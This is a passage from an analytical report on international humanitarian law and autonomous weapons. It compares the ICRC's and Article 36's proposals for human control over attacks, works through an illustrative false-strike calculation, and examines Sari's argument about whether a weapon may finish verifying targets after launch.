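In its discussion of precautions, the ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a different weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, or give civilians an effective warning, the law may require the attacker to use it. In the ICRC's view, a sensor or a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Sari would give the weapon's own checks more weight.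 On the ICRC's reading, using version C in a particular attack could be unlawful simply because version B was available, would have destroyed the same vehicles and would have exposed civilians to less danger.

### A calculation with invented figures

Some simple arithmetic shows what the different limits can achieve. All the figures are invented. Suppose that an area contains 70 civilian vehicles that look somewhat like air-defence vehicles. Each has a 0.8 chance of coming into view of a munition's sensors, and the software has a 0.01 chance of wrongly matching a vehicle that it sees. The average number of wrong strikes is:

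look-alikes in the area × chance of being sensed × chance of a false match

= 70 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.56

The area also contains five real air-defence vehicles. Each has the same 0.8 chance of coming into view, and the software correctly matches 90 per cent of those it sees, which gives an average of 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6 correct strikes. Adding the average of 0.56 wrong strikes gives a total of 4.16. About 13 per cent of strikes are therefore wrong, even though the software wrongly matches only 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it sees.

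The table shows what happens when the commander or the circumstances change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Civilian look-alikes | Real targets | Wrong strikes | Correct strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 5 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 13% |
| A tenth of the area, with the same mix of vehicles | 7 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.36 | 13% |
| The full area, in a place with less civilian traffic | 7 | 5 | 0.056 | 3.6 | 1.5% |
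| A stricter profile, with a false match at 0.002 and a correct match at 0.7 | 70 | 5 | 0.112 | 2.8 | 4% |
| A longer window, in which 70 more look-alikes arrive | 140 | 5 | 1.12 | 3.6 | 24% |

Shrinking the area to a tenth of its size reduces both wrong and correct strikes to a tenth, so each strike is as likely to be a mistake as before. Capping the number of strikes also leaves that likelihood unchanged. If the commander launches only two munitions, they will make at most about 0.27 wrong strikes on average, but 13 per cent of their strikes will still be wrong. Choosing a place with less civilian traffic, or a profile that fewer civilian vehicles match, makes each strike more likely to be right. With the stricter profile, however, the munitions also miss more of the real targets.

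Smaller limits therefore reduce the number of wrong strikes, while the choice of place and profile reduces the share of strikes that are wrong. The share determines how sure the commander can be about any one strike, which is what most military manuals address, and the number determines how many civilians are likely to die. A commander who shrinks the area but then covers the original 100 square kilometres in ten separate deployments can still expect 0.56 wrong strikes unless somebody checks the area again between deployments.

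An average of 0.56 wrong strikes can also make the risk look smaller than it is, because it is less than one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike in the starting case is about 43 per cent. With only seven look-alikes, it is between 5 and 6 per cent. The commander in the starting case could hardly claim to have ensured that every possible strike would be lawful.

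A longer window increases the risk to civilians in two ways. First, more civilian vehicles drive in, as the table shows. The table somewhat overstates this effect because it assumes that late arrivals are as likely to come into view as the others. Second, the munitions may scan the same lorry repeatedly. If the 0.01 chance of a false match applies to each scan, and the scans are independent, ten scans give a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one false match. In reality the scans wouldn't be fully independent, because software that correctly rejects a lorry once will probably reject it again from a similar angle, though it might still match it falsely from a new angle or in worse light. If dusk tripled the rate of false matches and changed nothing else, the starting case would produce 1.68 wrong strikes, or about 32 per cent of the total.

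This calculation is an aid to thought, not a legal test. The law sets no permitted rate of wrong strikes, and the ICRC stresses that the definitions of combatant and military objective are hard to reduce entirely to a formula. The calculation counts a strike on an empty lorry and a strike on a full school bus as equal mistakes. It leaves out people standing near the real targets, so a strike it counts as correct may still be disproportionate. It also leaves out changes of status, so a strike on a captured air-defence vehicle would count as correct.

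A more practical difficulty is estimating the inputs. Someone has to estimate how many look-alikes there are, and a false-match rate measured on a test range may not hold in a different country, season or light. Errors also tend to cluster. The software may identify almost every vehicle correctly but misidentify one model of milk tanker nearly every time. There would then be no wrong strikes on most days and several on the day those tankers make deliveries. If a commander can't give even a rough range for these figures, the ICRC's question can't yet be answered for that weapon in that place.

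### Which limits are already law?

The ICRC interprets existing law and also makes proposals for a new treaty, often within a few paragraphs of each other. The two are worth separating because a state can accept the interpretation and reject the proposals.

| Subject | Existing law, as the ICRC reads it | What the ICRC wants in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | The law already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit | An express ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
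| Types of object | Whatever triggers a strike must be a military objective at that moment, which is "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure for objects that are not military by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Area and duration | No fixed limit, but users must be able to judge every possible strike throughout both | Limits on both, without proposed figures |
| Number of strikes | No fixed limit, but each strike must be lawful | A limit on the number of engagements |
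| Civilians nearby | Attackers must avoid or minimise harm to them as far as feasible, and the expected harm must not be excessive | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Supervision and timely intervention as far as feasible, and otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

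The rule on civilians would add the most to existing law. Suppose an air-defence vehicle stands 300 metres from an occupied farmhouse, and the munition's small warhead would at worst break a window. Existing law allows a commander to attack the vehicle if the other rules are met, and the text of Additional Protocol I does not make the farmhouse decisive just because the weapon is autonomous. The proposed treaty rule would forbid the attack. The ICRC argues that a user who does not know where the strike will fall can't make a judgement as precise as "at worst a broken window". This is a strong argument for most uses, but it is weaker if the commander has checked every building in a small area.

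The restriction to military objectives by nature is harder to classify. The ICRC argues that the principle of distinction already requires users to choose targets whose legal status will probably not change before the strike. It doesn't quite claim that existing law prohibits every autonomous strike on other objects. If all civilians had left an island and enemy troops there drove ordinary pickup trucks, every pickup on the island would be in military use. A commander with very good evidence of the evacuation might lawfully use a pickup profile there today, but the treaty rule would prohibit it. Such cases are rare, and the rule would mostly forbid uses that are already unlawful or nearly so.

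The ICRC calls its recommendations "grounded in existing IHL principles and rules", and thinks that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead a state to many of the same limits. But it also describes the new rules as additional to existing law, and its working paper of August 2026 refers to strengthening the legal framework "beyond existing IHL" where necessary. These statements are compatible, since a review could lead to many of the limits without leading to all of them. It would therefore be wrong for a government to dismiss the whole list as new law, or for a campaigner to present it all as law already in force.

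The ICRC does not want to prohibit profile approval as such. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it interprets the law as requiring human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

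The working paper also shows which limits the ICRC most wanted to keep. The GGE's draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC asked states to restore it, along with a ban on targeting people. It did not propose a new paragraph confining the weapons to places without civilians, though its position paper still lists that limit. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. For now, the commander in version C therefore has to satisfy the general rules on attacks, and may lawfully exceed the limits the ICRC proposes for a treaty wherever those rules allow it.

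## How does Article 36 propose to keep human judgement over individual attacks?

The ICRC accepts that a commander may judge many attacks at once, when activating the weapon, if the limits on the weapon are tight enough. The organisation Article 36 is less willing to accept this. It wants a person to make a separate legal judgement for each attack, and worries that militaries will avoid this requirement by treating ever larger operations as a single attack. Since 2013 it has called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase it coined.

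### Where the phrase came from

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a promise of "human control" rules out very little by itself, because somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a doctrine note published by the Ministry of Defence two years earlier made this promise hard to interpret. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a person, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

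Article 36 uses the word "meaningful" to exclude token control. Article 36 (2016) gives the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding why. On this reasoning, a person's approval of each vehicle doesn't by itself make version B of the air-defence example good enough. The organisation deliberately chose a broad word and wanted states to work out how much control is enough.

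"Individual attacks" specifies what the person has to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), urged people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" to specify this, because they might mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or individual attacks. An off switch gives a person some control over the weapon. Control over the critical functions, which are selecting and striking targets, could mean that a person has to pick every target. Control over individual attacks falls between the two, and how demanding it is depends on how much one attack may include.

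Other campaigners took up the phrase but drew a stricter conclusion. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* also calls for control over individual attacks, not only whole operations, but argues that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it. Article 36 wants to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

### Why a person must judge each attack

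Richard Moyes set out the legal argument at the ICRC's expert meeting in March 2016. It starts from Article 57, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, so people must verify the target, choose the weapon and call off the attack if necessary. They must also judge whether a specific objective offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Moyes concludes that a machine may not identify and attack a military objective unless a person has applied legal judgement to an attack on "that specific military objective at that time".

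Moyes argues that machines never apply legal rules. If engineers program a munition to strike the heat patterns of armoured vehicles, it carries out a process, and the commander's legal assessment has to take account of what that process will do. Moyes therefore rejects the suggestion that engineers could program the legal judgement into the weapon, however good the software becomes.

Article 36 had given a further reason in 2013, in reply to the British ministry's remark that proportionality would be difficult for a machine to "solve". It argued that nobody can calculate the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Lawyers and armies disagree about where that point lies, and the law develops as people argue about the rules, choose to follow them and answer for their choices. A machine that always complied would not be making such a choice, and nobody wants to build one that could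 refuse.

The starting point is sound, since hardly anyone thinks a munition has legal duties. But the conclusion goes further than the treaty text. People can fulfil a duty with the help of instruments such as radar, and the words "at the time" in Article 52 concern when the object must be a military objective, not when a person must think about it. Moyes is also more cautious than the conclusion suggests, and denies that existing law straightforwardly imposes a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons. The argument shows that a person has to judge *an attack* in some particular circumstances, but not how detailed that judgement must be.

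### What happens if an "attack" keeps growing

If the law requires a judgement for each attack, a commander can make fewer judgements by making each attack bigger. Suppose the commander in version C starts with an attack that covers one square kilometre and lasts ten minutes. The commander can study recent pictures of the area and knows every house in it. With 100 square kilometres and two hours, the commander knows the roads and villages but not who will be on them. With a whole province and a month, the commander knows little more than that air-defence vehicles are military. The commander makes one legal judgement in each case, but the last has almost no content.

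Moyes warned in 2016 that autonomy could produce this kind of growth. At present, commanders make legal judgements at the tactical level, about particular strikes in particular places. If they judged only a broad campaign, they might correctly find that it would do more good than harm overall, even though many of its individual strikes were unlawful. A commander who judges a smaller area and a shorter time can assess specific risks to specific civilians.

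This is also why Article 36 thinks that national weapon reviews are not enough, although it takes its name from the treaty provision that requires them. Reviewers ask whether armed forces could use a new weapon lawfully in an attack. If new weapons lead everyone to accept that a single attack can last a month, a weapon that searches for targets for a month will pass the review that was supposed to restrain it.

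The ICRC prevents this by treating every strike as a separate attack. But its approach has a similar weakness, because a commander can also make a forecast that covers more and more strikes while knowing less and less about each. Both organisations therefore ask for limits on area and time. Article 36 reasons that when surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer period always means less control.

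### The gap between the profile and the target

By 2019 Article 36 had shifted its focus from the commander's judgement to the target profile, the part of the weapon that the commander has to judge. In *Target profiles*, it argues that every weapon of this kind necessarily has one. No person sets where and when the weapon strikes, so something inside it has to turn a sensor reading into a strike. Even a weapon that developed its own criteria for what to attack would have a profile, although no person would have written it.

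A profile only approximates the intended target, as the example of engine heat showed. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) used the term "proxy indicators" for the measurable features that stand in for a target.

The gap can be surprisingly large even for a crude weapon. Many anti-vehicle mines have a target profile of more than 150 kilograms of force, and armies use them on the assumption that people are too light to set them off. In research from 2001 that Article 36 cites, sports scientists at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can easily exceed that force. The gap is much smaller for a weapon that recognises the sound of one particular warship, because hardly anything else will match.

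Better sensors can only narrow this gap, because they don't detect changes in an object's legal status. This is one reason Article 36 wants limits on place and time as well as better profiles.

Some engineers and diplomats have suggested giving weapons a second kind of profile, for things they must not hit. For example, a munition might attack any vehicle with a certain heat-shape unless it detects a red cross nearby. Article 36 is wary of this idea. The law presumes that objects such as houses and schools are civilian, but the munition would spare only what it could recognise, so civilians would in effect have to identify themselves. It might also miss ambulances, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are often hard to see. Commanders might also trust the safeguard and use the weapon in places where they otherwise would not.

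The organisation accepts simpler versions, such as a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. It proposes that commanders may have such safeguards but should not rely on them when they estimate civilian harm. This removes the incentive to take more risks. It is also quite strict, since a commander would have to leave a safeguard out of the estimate even if thousands of tests had shown that it worked.

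### Why write rules about profiles?

Governments have argued for years about whether "autonomous" weapons differ from "automatic" ones, and whether any exist yet. A rule about target profiles avoids most of this argument because it applies to any weapon that strikes on the basis of sensor data, whether or not it uses AI. It also covers weapons whose parts are in different places. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) gives the example of an armed drone that one day strikes a target chosen by an operator, and the next day strikes one selected by a separate computer and sensor. The drone is part of an autonomous weapon system only on the second day, although the aircraft itself has not changed.

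The profile also connects the commander's expectations to the machine's behaviour, because a commander can ask what will set off the weapon and engineers can test the answer. States have previously regulated weapons according to what sets them off. In negotiations on landmines, they discussed over-sensitive fuzes and devices that set off a mine when someone handles it, because these could make an anti-vehicle mine behave like an anti-personnel mine.

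### The proposed rules

Article 36's *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems* separates the problem of deciding which weapons are fundamentally unacceptable from that of keeping human control over the rest. It starts with all weapons that apply force based on sensor data that no person has evaluated, at a time and place that no person has set. This category includes missile-defence guns, but Article 36 tried to reassure states in its 2024 submission that it did not want to ban them, since their users can understand what triggers them and control where and for how long they operate.

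Within the category, Article 36 would ban weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. Its November 2019 policy note gives two examples of the second kind. One is a weapon whose target profile changes after activation without a commander's approval. The other is a weapon whose target profile was built by machine learning, if the commander does not know which characteristics will actually trigger a strike and so can't tell what might trigger one by mistake.

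The example of machine learning could cover many systems, since even engineers usually can't list the features that image-recognition software has learned to respond to. Read strictly, the note would ban most drones that search for vehicles by camera. It is also hard to reconcile with the organisation's view, from three months earlier, that a commander who knows what will set off the weapon need not know the sensor values. Testers can find out that a network confuses milk tankers with missile launchers without knowing why. But they will find this out only if they think to show it milk tankers, and Article 36 warns that the objects such software confuses may not look alike to a person.

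By 2024 the organisation had softened this position. Article 36 now proposes a general rule that users must sufficiently understand the weapon, and a ban on weapons that make this impossible. Whether a machine-learned profile of an enemy tank meets the rule would depend on how that particular software works and how its outputs affect the weapon's behaviour. The new approach is more workable, but it leaves much more to the judgement of national reviewers, which the organisation had earlier been reluctant to rely on.

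Users of all the remaining weapons would have several duties:

- They must understand the weapon, including which unintended objects match its profile.
- They must evaluate the place where they will use it.
- They must limit the area and duration so that they can apply the existing legal rules in a meaningful way.
- They must make their legal judgement close enough in time to the weapon's operation for it to remain relevant.
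- They must control how many times the weapon can strike within one attack, and understand how much force each strike will apply.

The last two duties come from the 2019 papers and are not in the 2024 list. A limit on the number of strikes has a precedent in the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which exempts certain sensor-guided munitions from its ban partly because each contains only a few submunitions. Article 36 proposes no figures for any of these limits. It supports mechanisms that switch off or destroy a weapon, but in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) it cautions against treating them as a solution in themselves.

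The duty to understand the weapon has been hard to get into the GGE's drafts. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) named it as one of two major elements missing from the November draft, which did at least call for predictable and explainable weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that a later draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

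### Each object or each attack?

Some of Article 36's wording suggests that a person must assess every object. In 2013, Article 36 wanted operators to have information on "why any specific object has been suggested as a target". Moyes's phrase "that specific military objective at that time" suggests the same. On this reading, version C would be unlawful however small the area.

But Article 36 demands a human judgement for each *bounded attack*, which may include several objects. The 2013 paper already accepted this. In 2016 Moyes repeated that an attack may involve several applications of force against several target objects, as long as it has some boundary in space, time or concept. The 2019 papers propose that users control the number of strikes "within an individual attack", which would make no sense if every strike were a new attack. Article 36 also thinks that crews can use missile-defence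 guns with meaningful human control, even though nobody assesses each incoming missile before the gun fires.

An example that Moyes gave at the ICRC meeting shows how the two ideas fit together. A weapon strikes the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. Moyes thinks this might be reasonable if the commander knows that the group is in a bounded area and knows that area well. The commander has then judged the group as the "specific military objective" without picking out each vehicle. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander understands less of the surroundings, and at some point the legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Moyes acknowledges that the law alone does not determine where that point is.

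Version C could therefore pass or fail. If the enemy's air-defence vehicles form one battery in a wood that the commander has studied, sending several munitions to destroy them may be a single attack, which needs one human judgement. If the vehicles are spread over 100 square kilometres near different villages, the strikes look like several attacks, and the munitions must not go from one to the next without a new human decision. Article 36 also opposes treating distinct military objectives as one. The commander could hardly make six decisions in advance at 14:00, because without knowing where the vehicles are, he or she could not tell one decision from another.

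Article 36 thus counts fewer attacks than the ICRC does, but it may require more human decisions. This is because, if no civilians were in the area, the ICRC would let the commander judge all six strikes at activation.

| Question | Article 36 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| What is one attack? | One or more strikes within limits of place, time and purpose | Each strike on a specific person or object |
| When must a person judge? | Separately for each attack, and close to it in time | At activation, for every possible strike |
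| Which objects may the weapon target? | Its scheme has no general restriction to military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| May civilians be nearby? | One option in the 2019 paper bars use where civilian objects that match the profile are mixed with military ones | Only places without civilians or civilian objects |
| Which weapons are too hard to control? | Those whose users cannot sufficiently understand them | Those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |

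The row on civilians would affect where a Harpy could be used. The option in the 2019 paper would not rule out using it near a town if no civilian radar in the area matched its signal library, but the commander would still have to judge the harm to people near the enemy radar. The ICRC's proposed treaty rule would prohibit using it there.

### Does "individual attacks" add something to the law?

Critics can point out that Additional Protocol I does not require "meaningful human control" or limit each human decision to one attack. In its 2011 note, the British ministry assumed that the existing rules allowed a weapon to attack without a human decision on the target. When Turkey joined the consensus on a text in the GGE, it understood the references to control and human judgement as setting no legal standards beyond existing IHL, according to a United Nations transcript.

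In 2013, Article 36 acknowledged that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack. Article 36 (2014) describes human control over when, where and how weapons are used as "implicit in existing international law". This requirement did not need to be written down while every weapon depended on a person to aim it, but Article 36 wants states to make it explicit.

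The organisation also argues that the case for a treaty holds whichever side is right about existing law. If a government thinks the law already forbids attacks without such control, it loses nothing by supporting a treaty that makes this explicit. If it thinks the law allows them, as Britain did in its note, the law has a gap. This argument works against a government that has promised to keep weapons under human control, as Britain had, but not against one that sees nothing wrong with such attacks.

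Article 36 drew up a list of questions for governments that consider existing law sufficient, asking what that law permits. The questions include whether a commander may use a weapon without knowing what else it might identify as a target, and whether a target profile may change after activation. Governments that regard the law as sufficient but answer these questions differently are relying on different rules.

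Requiring a separate judgement on each attack is closer to existing law than the objection suggests, because the duties in Article 57 already apply to each attack. A headquarters may approve thirty air strikes in one meeting, but it normally has a file on each target and can reject one strike while approving the rest. The commander in version C has only one file for all the strikes. The ICRC also gives some support to the demand for a timely judgement. In a 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes, it said that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the strike, and that planning assumptions must remain valid until then.

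The critics are right that the more detailed parts of the scheme go beyond Additional Protocol I, which does not require commanders to ignore a weapon's safeguards when they estimate civilian harm, or to set a maximum number of strikes for each attack. The British position also has a better argument than the one in the note. A commander can claim to have assessed the law personally, rather than leaving that to the software, on good evidence that the software will strike only lawful targets in a given place and period. Article 36 accepts such a judgement for a missile-defence gun, so its disagreement with this commander is about how large the place and how long the period may be.

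## If each target must be verified, may the weapon complete the check after launch?

A commander who trusts the version C munitions to strike only lawful targets relies on them to distinguish air-defence vehicles from lorries after launch. If Article 57 requires a check of each object, the munitions are doing part of that check. Sari thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who believes that only people may make the legal assessments.

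### Sari's dilemma

Sari's argument has five steps:

1. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the particular object that they will strike, not only its type.
2. When a person activates an autonomous weapon, there is no particular object to verify, because the weapon hasn't found one yet.
3. The person therefore can't finish the verification at activation.
4. After activation the weapon selects and strikes without human intervention, so the rest of the verification falls to the weapon.
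5. Either the law lets a machine do the rest, or nobody can ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully.

Sari directs this argument at the ICRC, which holds that judgements about lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes" but doesn't regard every autonomous weapon as unlawful. Sari thinks the ICRC has to give up one of these positions.

Step 4 is weaker than the others because many autonomous weapons have a supervisor. If the supervisor can see the vehicle a munition has selected, has time to look at it and can call off the strike, they can finish verifying the target after activation. The dilemma is strongest for weapons that don't allow this, such as the Harpy, a jammed drone or a ship's gun that fires faster than its crew can judge.

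The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out "certain technical tasks". Sari replies that nobody has explained how to separate these from legal tasks. Software that matches a camera image against a target profile is processing data, but it is also determining whether the object belongs to a class that the attacker may lawfully strike.

### How two weapons divide the check

Sari compares the Harpy with the imagined SPICE-250 type weapon that searches for both air-defence systems and artillery, to show how much of the check a machine may take over. The table follows Sari's four tasks.

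| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 type weapon searching for several classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is lawful to attack | People, before launch | People, before launch, for each class |
| Gathering information about the object | People supply the signal library; the weapon picks up the radar's signal | People supply the profiles; the weapon's camera records the object's appearance |
| Judging whether the information is good enough | The weapon, at a level of certainty that people set | The weapon, at a level of certainty that people set |
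| Confirming that this object is the one to strike | The weapon, from the signal | The weapon, which classifies the object, may rank it against others and tracks it until the strike |

Sari considers the Harpy's share modest because the same emission defines the class of targets and confirms the individual target. The Harpy also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, so it doesn't have to keep track of one vehicle among several. People can check the signal library for mistakes before launch.

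The SPICE-250 type weapon does much more. It relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. A self-propelled gun is a military objective because it is an enemy artillery weapon, but the camera registers only features such as a long barrel and tracks. A tracked crane with its boom lowered might look similar. The weapon must also follow the chosen vehicle from detection to impact, and start again if it loses track of the vehicle.

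Sari also worries that software that learns would start to change the definition of a target that people had approved if it adjusted its own profiles or its required level of certainty. Rafael describes the learning as taking place before the strike, so an armed force could avoid this problem by testing the finished profile and preventing any further changes.

### The case that no autonomous weapon is lawful

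According to Sari, the law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that autonomous weapons are unlawful, because the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and automated systems can't.

The best case for this view starts with discretion, which lets a person respond to a reason that nobody thought of beforehand. Suppose that at 15:10 a munition in version C finds an air-defence vehicle with its radar folded down, its crew standing in a row beside it and a white sheet tied to the mast. Nobody included a white sheet in the profile, so the vehicle still matches and the munition would strike. A person watching might not know what the sheet meant, but could wait and find out.

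The munition has correctly identified the vehicle, but nobody has considered this particular case, so better recognition software doesn't solve the problem. Similarly, a judge who set every sentence by formula before the trial might usually reach a fair result, but would do so without hearing the defendant.

The rules on doubt lend this view some support. Sari cites Damian Copeland's argument that words such as "doubt" refer to human thinking, so a state may insist that people apply those rules. Sari answers that the rule only prescribes what to do when information is insufficient, and that a munition complies by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low. That works if the doubt is about whether the object is a lorry, but not for the white sheet, because the software may correctly identify an air-defence vehicle with 99 per cent confidence.

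Even so, the conclusion is too broad. A captain who switches on a Phalanx in an empty sea can consider in advance what might fly at the ship, and may reasonably conclude that no surprise would make it wrong to shoot. States have also accepted some weapons that find their own targets, such as the sensor-guided munitions that the treaty on cluster munitions exempts from its ban. Although the exemption doesn't settle whether a particular use is lawful, it is hard to reconcile with the view that none is. The argument from discretion is strongest where unforeseen reasons to hold fire are likely, as they are around people and in towns, so it supports strict limits better than a total ban.

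### The case for letting the weapon finish the check

Article 57 specifies who has the duty and what they must do, but not the means. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that the article's rules prescribe an analysis that somebody or something must complete, and that weapons may in future complete it as well as people or better. He also notes that the states discussing autonomous weapons had not agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and striking targets.

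Three other lawyers whom Sari cites also leave room for machines:

- Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a human, and not software, complete the steps of a targeting process.
- Bill Boothby thinks that the wording of Article 57 leaves open whether a person or a machine takes the precautions.
- Marco Sassòli holds that the rules address only humans, but that these humans may be far from the attack in both time and place. They must define the parameters by which the machine attacks, and make sure that it has the information it needs to apply them.

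Sassòli's condition is the most useful of these because it gives the commander something to check. Suppose the commander in version C adds the parameter "only vehicles still in enemy hands", to avoid striking one that friendly troops have captured. The parameter makes legal sense, but the weapon can't apply it with a camera alone, because a camera can't show who owns a vehicle. The commander would have to send the munitions up-to-date positions of friendly forces, or keep the munitions out of any area where those forces might be towing vehicles away.

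Some arguments for this view are weaker. Sari, citing Robert Frau, relies partly on the French text of the treaty, arguing that its phrase for "those who" plan or decide is not limited to natural persons. Even if the phrase could include an organisation such as a headquarters, that wouldn't mean it includes a munition.

The drafters' references to radar and infra-red sensors also give only limited support to version C. A gunner who sees something hot through an infra-red sight still decides whether to fire, but in version C no one makes a decision after the sensor reading. A defender of version C has to claim that a person may decide at 14:00 to strike whatever later passes a test. People do make such conditional decisions, but these decisions are only as good as the test, and the person has to know how well the test works where the weapon will apply it.

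### Can the ICRC reject both conclusions?

The ICRC's paper appeared before Sari's and contains no reply to it. The reply considered here is reconstructed from the ICRC's text, and the assessment of that reply is this report's own, not the stated position of either side.

The ICRC could deny step 3. The duty is to take feasible care, so a commander might fulfil it at activation by being sufficiently sure that whatever the weapon strikes will be a lawful target. One can verify an object without first picking it out by verifying everything it could be. For example, a nurse who has checked every bottle in a cabinet has checked the one a colleague will take tonight, even though neither of them knows yet which one that will be.

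A commander can check the targets before launch if nothing can enter or leave the area unnoticed. For example, if reconnaissance shows that a fenced enemy base contains only air-defence vehicles, the commander has looked at every possible target before launch. The munition still has to hit what it detects, but it doesn't have to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

In version C, traffic can enter the area for two hours, so nobody can check all of it in advance. The commander's confidence depends largely on how well the munitions will sort vehicles that no person has seen. In that case the ICRC's reply depends on the machine's check, which is close to what Sari wants the ICRC to admit.

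In its paper, the ICRC also requires people to assess whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. A commander could therefore let the software sort the vehicles and personally judge whether it sorts them well enough in this area, on this day. Sari would call the sorting a delegated part of verification, whereas the ICRC could still call it a technical task under human judgement. Either way, the commander needs the same test results and knowledge of the traffic. But the ICRC would have to qualify its statement that people must determine whether an object is a military objective, because only the software assesses the particular vehicle.

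The reply also covers only some targets. The ICRC itself rejects "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of objects as military objectives, though it makes a partial exception for those that are military by nature. Advance assurance might therefore be enough for air-defence vehicles, but it would hardly be enough for vans that an army has borrowed.

A more serious difficulty is that the treaty requires *everything* feasible. If the labels on the nurse's bottles sometimes fall off, and the colleague could easily look before taking one, the earlier check was not everything the two could feasibly do. Likewise, being sufficiently sure at 14:00 fulfils the duty only if no useful further check becomes feasible before the strike. The ICRC can therefore avoid the dilemma for well-controlled uses, but the duty continues after activation. Its own demands for supervision, and for attackers to keep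 analysing information during the attack, support this conclusion.

### Does the dilemma also catch mines?

SIPRI calls autonomous weapons time-delay weapons by definition. In this report's analysis, delay alone doesn't cause the dilemma, which arises when there is no particular object to check, however short the delay. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a particular bunker, but its users can verify the bunker before launch, although they may need to check it again. A sensor-fused shell searches for only a few seconds, yet its crew may not know which vehicle it will hit.

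An anti-vehicle mine fits the first three steps. Soldiers who bury one in a road can't verify the vehicle that will set it off next month, and a pressure plate can't finish the check for them because it measures only weight. If Sari's argument applied in full, the users of such a mine could never fulfil the duty. States have not taken that view. In 1996 they restricted anti-vehicle mines but did not ban them. A 1907 treaty on sea mines that explode on contact had already required some mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, a rule that would have made little sense if all such mines were unlawful.

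Sari's view is that an ordinary mine doesn't select a target. That is a good reason to leave mines out of a definition of autonomous weapons, but the duty to verify applies to attacks with any weapon, and the view doesn't explain how people who use mines fulfil it. A mine makes almost no check and a Harpy makes a fairly good one, so the use of a mine can't be easier to reconcile with that duty than the use of a Harpy.

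One possible explanation is that laying a mine isn't yet an attack. Another is that the special treaties on mines settle the matter for mines alone. A third, which is the reply available to the ICRC, is that a person may do everything feasible before anyone knows what the weapon will hit. Mines therefore give that reply some support, but they are an uncomfortable precedent because most states later banned anti-personnel mines.

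### When does the proportionality rule apply?

Sari also concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once a person or the weapon has chosen the actual target, because nobody can assess the expected civilian harm or military advantage without knowing what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it. If the weapon chooses the target, the rule applies only after activation.

Two other precautions depend on the target in the same way. An attacker must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, which is hard to do fully without knowing where the strike will fall. And if several targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. If a munition finds one radar beside a farmhouse and an equally valuable one in a quarry, it should strike the one in the quarry, but a munition programmed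 to rank radars by signal strength may strike the other. The commander can't choose between the radars at launch, but can refuse to launch a weapon that would select targets badly.

Sari is probably right that nobody can *complete* the assessment before there is a target, but the claim that the rule doesn't apply until then is too strong. The rule forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a commander can expect such harm without knowing the exact target. If almost any strike in a crowded town would kill many civilians for little gain, sending ten munitions over it seems to be the wrong decision. On Sari's strict reading, the rule would begin to apply only when a munition had picked a vehicle, and by then there might be no person making decisions about the attack.

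Other lawyers place the assessment at different times. Boothby, whom Sari criticises on this point, thinks the rule already applies before the software determines that an object is a military objective. Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari also cites, accepts a calculation made entirely at the planning stage only for autonomous weapons that carry out pre-planned missions and can't loiter. The most convincing position is that the commander must refuse a launch likely to cause excessive harm and also arrange for somebody or something to deal with what the weapon finds later. Sari agrees that the commander remains bound by the rule after activation, and describes three ways to comply with it.

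### Three ways to comply

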